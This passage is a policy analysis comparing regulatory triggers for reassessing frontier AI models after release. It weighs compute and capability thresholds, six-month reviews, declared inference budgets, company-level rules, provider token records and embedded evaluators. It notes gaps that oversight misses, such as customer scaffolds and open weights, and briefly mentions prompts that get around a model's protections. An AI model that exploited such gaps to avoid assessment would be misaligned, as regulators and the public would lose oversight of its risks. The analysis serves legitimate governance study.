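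Most of these events are much easier to identify than a fourfold rise in effective compute. A developer knows when it has finished a round of reinforcement learning or connected a model to a new tool, and an auditor could check the date against the company's records. Automated tests would also take less staff time than the full evaluations that Anthropic struggled to complete every three months, but they would still need large enough token budgets and good enough scaffolds to reveal what had changed.

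## Proposed triggers, and what each would catch or cost

METR's template lists events that a developer can see for itself. Other proposals would trigger a new assessment based on compute, measured capability, a fixed schedule, the size of the company or the records of the services that run the model. Three changes to one model show how these triggers differ.

Take the developer from the earlier legal example, who trained a model with 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, three-quarters of the EU threshold. The developer tested it with up to 1 million tokens per task. Customers use the model through an API, a connection that lets their own programs send it requests. After release:

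1. The developer lets customers use 10 million tokens per task, ten times as many as before.
2. A customer builds a much better scaffold for the model and doesn't tell the developer.
3. The developer runs a short round of reinforcement learning, using 1% of the original training compute, and replaces the model without changing its name.

### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord describes an update to compute thresholds under which the rules would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. They would also cover models above a smaller figure, such as 10^24 FLOP, if post-training has prepared them to use a lot of inference compute. DeepSeek-R1 would meet the second condition, although it is far below the thresholds in EU and Californian law.

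Ord himself objects that this adds complexity and blurs the clear line that makes thresholds useful. A regulator can count FLOP, but would also have to decide how much reasoning training is enough. The s1 experiment, which needed less than half an hour of fine-tuning, shows how hard that would be. A hobbyist who did the same to a large enough open model could create a regulated model in an afternoon.

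The second threshold also determines which models are covered but doesn't set when to test them again. If the example model could already reason at length, it would have been under the rules since its release, and none of the three changes would trigger anything new. If it was an ordinary chat model until the reinforcement learning update, that update would bring it under the rules for the first time.

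Ord has become less pessimistic about governance based on thresholds. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the March 2025 version of his essay, he expected rapid growth in inference compute to "derail" this approach. By October he wrote that the growth would complicate it.

### Capability tests as the threshold

Ord also suggests that regulators could rely more on capability tests run with large inference budgets. Ansari describes related proposals by Watson, who would replace training compute with a weighted score that also counts inference scaling and scaffolds, and by Pacchiardi and colleagues, who would classify models by their performance in four cognitive domains.

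This deals well with the larger token limit, because an original test that used 10 million tokens would have covered the new limit before the developer introduced it. The regulator would still have to choose a token budget for each kind of task, and AISI's results suggest that cyber exercises would need a far larger one than medical questions.

Nobody knows which models exceed a capability threshold until someone tests them, and lawmakers adopted compute thresholds partly to avoid testing every model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise the deeper problem that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They think one of the main purposes of regulation, for now, is to help settle those questions, so a law that applies only to models already known to be dangerous would come too late.

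A capability threshold would catch the reinforcement-learning update only if someone reran the tests on the new weights, and the customer's scaffold only if the original testers had built one about as good. The threshold therefore needs a separate rule about when and how to test.

### Fixed intervals

Testing on a fixed schedule doesn't require anyone to judge whether a change is important. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for lawmakers to require regular risk reports from frontier developers, in addition to the safety frameworks and model reports that California and New York already require.

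How much can change between two reports? Suppose the length of task that the best models can manage doubles every 4.7 months. Over an interval of *t* months it grows by this factor:

growth = 2^(t / 4.7)

For six months, the result is about 2.4. AISI's cyber tests suggest that progress can be much faster, so the table also shows growth for a 45-day doubling time, the middle of The Decoder's range at the larger token budget.

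| Time between tests | Growth if task length doubles every 4.7 months | Growth if it doubles every 45 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 times | 17 times |
| 12 months | 5.9 times | about 280 times |

The last figure relies on the unreliable assumption that a very fast trend will continue for a year. But the range shows that an interval suited to one rate of progress can be far too long for another.

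These trends compare each new leading model with earlier ones, so they don't mean that any single model becomes 2.4 times as capable in six months. A model whose weights, tools and token limit stay the same may not improve, and most of the growth comes from new models that should get their own assessments before release. The calculation is therefore a better guide to how quickly a company's overall risk report goes out of date than to how often the company should retest one old model.

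A single model's test result can depend more on the test conditions than on the date. In AISI's narrow cyber tests, the larger token budget lengthened the best models' time horizon sevenfold, the same gain as 13 months of progress if time horizons double every 4.7 months.

With a good test, testing every six months would catch both the larger token limit and the reinforcement-learning update. A change made at a random point between tests would go untested for three months on average, and one made just after a test would go untested for nearly six. The gain from the customer's scaffold is harder to catch, because the testers may not know the scaffold exists. They would catch the gain only if they had found a similar way to use the model.

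### New tools, access and token limits

The EU's Code of Practice and METR's template both allow a developer to test when it changes a model's tools or users, which avoids the wait. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a poster for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes more specific rules about inference. They could be added to the EU's Code as technical annexes:

- The provider declares the largest reasoning budget that customers can set for one call to the model. Auditors check this against signed API specifications and logs.
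- The provider runs its tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget.
- For high-risk uses, the provider keeps full records of the model's reasoning and shows them to auditors on request.

The first two rules would catch the tenfold increase in the token limit, because the provider would have to declare the new maximum and test at it. An auditor could check whether the provider had done both, which is much easier than deciding whether a change was "material".

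The main weakness is that the declaration covers a single call, while an agent can make hundreds of calls for one task. If each of 500 calls uses 100,000 tokens, the task uses 50 million, the budget at which AISI's models did much better, but the declared maximum remains 100,000. Caparelli Piochi recognises that agents make the problem worse and gives the example of a cybersecurity agent. The underlying model looks safe when tested on single calls, but the agent can use a code tool and web search to look for weaknesses and test attacks repeatedly. A limit on the whole task would be more useful, although a customer could still divide a task among several accounts.

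The poster also overstates how much compute agents use. It suggests that agents' work can take far more compute than training the model did. This may be true of all customers together, but a single task uses far less. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a task of 50 million tokens takes roughly 4 × 10^18 FLOP, about a millionth of the training compute. A single task can be dangerous while using too little compute for any regulator to notice in a national total.

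Caparelli Piochi names other limits. The original provider of an open-weight model doesn't control how long others run it, so it could only publish advice in the model's documentation. The rules don't cover distillation. A record of a model's reasoning helps an auditor only if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

None of the three rules would catch the small reinforcement-learning update, since the token limit stays the same. METR's template would, because it includes a light test after each phase of post-training. Neither the rules nor the template would catch the customer's scaffold, unless it is put to a high-risk use and an auditor later reads the records.

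Microsoft opposed even a limited duty to report inference compute. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which the company sent to the German government in April 2025, argues that the AI Act is concerned only with compute used to develop a model. It also asks the Code's drafters not to make model providers evaluate whole systems, because the Act has separate rules for those. This division of work is reasonable for a recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model, but it works less well for a scaffold that makes the model better at hacking, since the scaffold's builder may have no duty to test anything.

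### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large AI developers instead of particular models, perhaps to any company whose annual spending on AI research or computing power passes a set amount. They expect this to cover few firms, since only five to ten in the United States build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case with SB 1047, a California bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI introduced o1. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

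They also expect training compute to become harder to define. If a training run crashes and restarts from a checkpoint, should the developer count the repeated part twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute? A company might also use a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a powerful successor below the threshold. American states could count compute differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Companies would have reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold, and regulators would have to spend time checking their figures.

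A company-level rule avoids most of this, because a large developer stays covered no matter how it improves its model. Such a rule could also cover how the developer handles secret research methods, or the risk that an employee sabotages safety-critical systems, neither of which is a property of a model.

Ord sees a further advantage for models that a company uses internally, because he reads the EU's threshold as requiring oversight only when a provider puts a model on the EU market. On that reading, a company could make its best model much more capable without outsiders knowing. Ansari cites Pistillo, who argues instead that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. The question matters because OpenAI's unreleased research model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

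A spending threshold can miss improvements to existing models because they can be very cheap, as R1 and s1 show. A small firm with an open model could do similar work without coming near the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a gap of this kind because their proposal addresses novel risks from the most advanced systems and isn't meant to be the only form of AI regulation.

They also deliberately leave open what a covered company would have to do. Even if the example's developer is large enough to be covered, the token limit and the reinforcement-learning update would lead to a new test only if the law required testing after such changes. The customer would probably be too small to be covered.

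### Oversight through cloud and model providers

Ansari proposes that governments oversee advanced models after training by using controls already built into the services through which most customers reach them. These services identify each account and count its input and output tokens, often with a separate count for hidden reasoning. They also limit how quickly each customer can use the model, and may filter its answers.

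His taxonomy contains twenty mechanisms. He rated each on how close the technology is to being used, based on documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

| Rating | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology already in commercial use | 15 | counting tokens, identifying accounts, limiting use, suspending access |
| About two to three years away | 2 | proof that a model ran inside protected hardware |
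| About five to ten years away | 2 | mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | measuring the energy used by each request |

Companies built the technology in the first row mainly for billing, security and sharing out computing capacity, and its existence doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on it. Ansari also rated thirteen of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model itself. Someone who can fine-tune a model can remove the protections inside it, and someone running open weights on private hardware can avoid the service.

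Anthropic's rate limits protect the service from overload, but they would hardly hinder an attacker with one important target. Ansari reports that the lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute and the highest up to 10 million. At those rates, a model could read 50 million tokens in about 28 hours on the lowest tier or 5 minutes on the highest.

Token records are more promising for detecting changes in use. A provider could report when many customers begin using ten times as much compute per task, and a regulator could then ask whether the model's assessment covered such use. Ansari compares this to money laundering rules, which require banks to report suspicious or unusually large payments. Authorities adjust those reporting thresholds over time, and AI regulators would need to do the same because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given result.

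The records would show less about a new scaffold. A provider might see more tokens and tool calls from one customer, but not whether the customer had built a better accounting assistant or a better hacking tool. Reading the requests might reveal which, but it would intrude on the customer's privacy. The small reinforcement-learning update might leave no trace in the records, since customers could keep using the model in the same way. Providers offer tools for reporting test results, but none of the four companies signs the results so that an outsider can verify them.

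The ratings are provisional. Ansari made them alone. A second person rechecked seven of the twenty readiness ratings and agreed with five. Nobody rechecked his judgements about different opponents. He searched the companies' documents by keyword, including an Amazon user guide of about 4,800 pages, so he may have missed details. He presents oversight through providers as one layer alongside controls on hardware and exports.

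### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Anthropic's policy proposal to lawmakers also calls for regular work with at least one qualified independent evaluator.

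An embedded evaluator could see changes that the company never announces publicly. In the example, the evaluator could compare the model before and after the short round of reinforcement learning, and learn of the higher token limit while the company was still planning it. The evaluator could also review updates the company considers too minor to test.

How well this works depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see and whether the company can end the arrangement after an unwelcome result. An evaluator who relies on the company for access, computing power and future work may hesitate to criticise it. A voluntary promise also doesn't cover developers that don't make one.

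A self-regulatory organisation could bind every frontier developer. This is an industry body whose rules have the force of law under the supervision of a government agency. An article in Lawfare describes how one could work for AI. Critics fear that industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. The article argues that careful governance design can address both dangers, with appeals to the supervising agency and then to the federal courts. The body could require embedded evaluators and set their access, but the companies would still have influence over the organisation that wrote the rules.

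In its April 2025 submission, Microsoft wanted outside assessment to remain optional. It said that few outside experts are qualified to assess severe risks at the model level, and that no standards yet exist for judging their work. If the shortage is as serious as Microsoft says, a rule that put evaluators in every company could spread the available experts very thinly.

### How the proposals handle the three changes

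The table assumes that each proposal works as intended and that the model is available only through the developer's own service. A change counts as "caught" if it would lead to a suitable test or if an earlier test would already have covered it.

| Proposal | Tenfold larger token limit | Customer's new scaffold | Small reinforcement-learning update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, lower compute threshold (Ord) | missed | missed | unclear |
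| Capability tests with large budgets (Ord) | caught | unclear | unclear |
| New test every six months | caught, with a delay | unclear | caught, with a delay |
| Test after a change in tools, access or limits | caught | missed | missed |
| Declared budget and tests at the maximum (Caparelli Piochi) | caught | missed | missed |
| Rules for large companies (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | unclear | missed | unclear |
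| Oversight through providers (Ansari) | caught | unclear | missed |
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | caught | unclear | caught |

No proposal reliably catches a scaffold built by a customer, because the developer doesn't know about it and the customer has no duty to report it. The best available response is to test the model with a strong scaffold before release, leave a margin for better ones, and then check the provider's records for signs that customers have built scaffolds stronger than the one tested.

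The results are worse for open-weight models because anyone can raise the token budget or continue the training, and the developer has no records to check. Capability tests with large token budgets would still be useful because they take place before the developer releases the weights.

### What frequent testing costs

Experts supported testing after release in principle before any of these proposals appeared. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 of whom replied. On average, respondents agreed with all 50 statements about what leading developers should do, including that they should continually evaluate models for dangerous capabilities after deployment, taking account of new information about the models' capabilities and how people use them. The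 survey predates reasoning models, and agreement with such a broad statement doesn't show how often experts would want a full test.

If a developer released an update every month and tested each one for the 20 business days suggested in the EU's Code, testing would take about 240 days a year, almost every working day. Parallel teams could shorten the wait for customers but would require more specialists and computing power.

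Microsoft made this objection to the EU early in 2025. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* says reports every six months are not based on risk and would divert safety engineers and researchers "towards producing redundant documentation". It proposes updates only after major shifts in a model's risk profile. The document doesn't name its author, but Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to Germany's economics ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists.

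Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reports that twelve digital-sector associations made a similar complaint, calling the reporting duties in the Code's third draft too cumbersome.

Anthropic's trouble with its own three-month deadline somewhat supports this objection. But a problem with Microsoft's alternative is that a company may not know a model's risk profile has shifted until it tests the model, and a small round of training can have large effects. Microsoft partly acknowledged this in April, when it opposed detailed risk reports early in development because post-training and later tests give a much clearer view of a model's risks. By the same reasoning, a report written before the latest round of post-training may already be out of date.

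The final Code's exceptions to the six-month rule partly addressed the objection, and Microsoft signed the Code. Anthropic, which would also bear the cost, now wants the law to require regular reports from all frontier developers, so views within the industry differ.

Delay can also make a model less safe. Suppose users find a prompt that gets around the model's protections, and the developer trains the model to refuse it. If that update needs a full assessment, the prompt may keep working for four more weeks. A rule could let the developer release urgent fixes immediately and test them afterwards, but the developer would then have a reason to call ordinary improvements urgent.

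Requiring a heavy test for each update would also encourage developers to combine updates. A developer that merged twelve monthly updates into two would avoid ten assessments, but customers would wait longer for corrections, and testers would find it harder to tell which change had caused a problem. If only "substantial" updates needed a test, a company could avoid even more tests by describing its updates as minor. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect similar behaviour around compute thresholds, followed by audits that burden both sides heavily and add little safety.

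Light tests after every update reduce these incentives, because a company gains little by avoiding a test that takes an hour. Releasing in stages also helps. Ansari describes a sequence from Qin and colleagues in which a developer checks a change, tries it in isolation, runs it alongside the existing version, and then decides whether to release it. The developer can return to the earlier version if something goes wrong.

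The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers another precedent in its rules for medical devices that contain AI. Since a 2022 change in the law, it has had explicit authority to approve a plan for later changes along with the device itself. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then update the device without a new application, as long as it stays within the approved plan.

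For the example model, such a plan could include the higher token limit and specify the tests required before raising it. It could allow routine reinforcement learning as long as scores on dangerous tasks stayed below agreed limits. This would let small fixes through quickly and give the developer less reason to save them up. The plan could not cover a scaffold the developer didn't know about.

The comparison is limited because the FDA approves a device for a stated medical use. Software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans has a fairly clear measure of success, and a manufacturer can test an update on scans with known results. A general-purpose model isn't limited to a stated use, so an update could keep every score within the agreed limits and still improve a dangerous ability that nobody thought to include in the plan.
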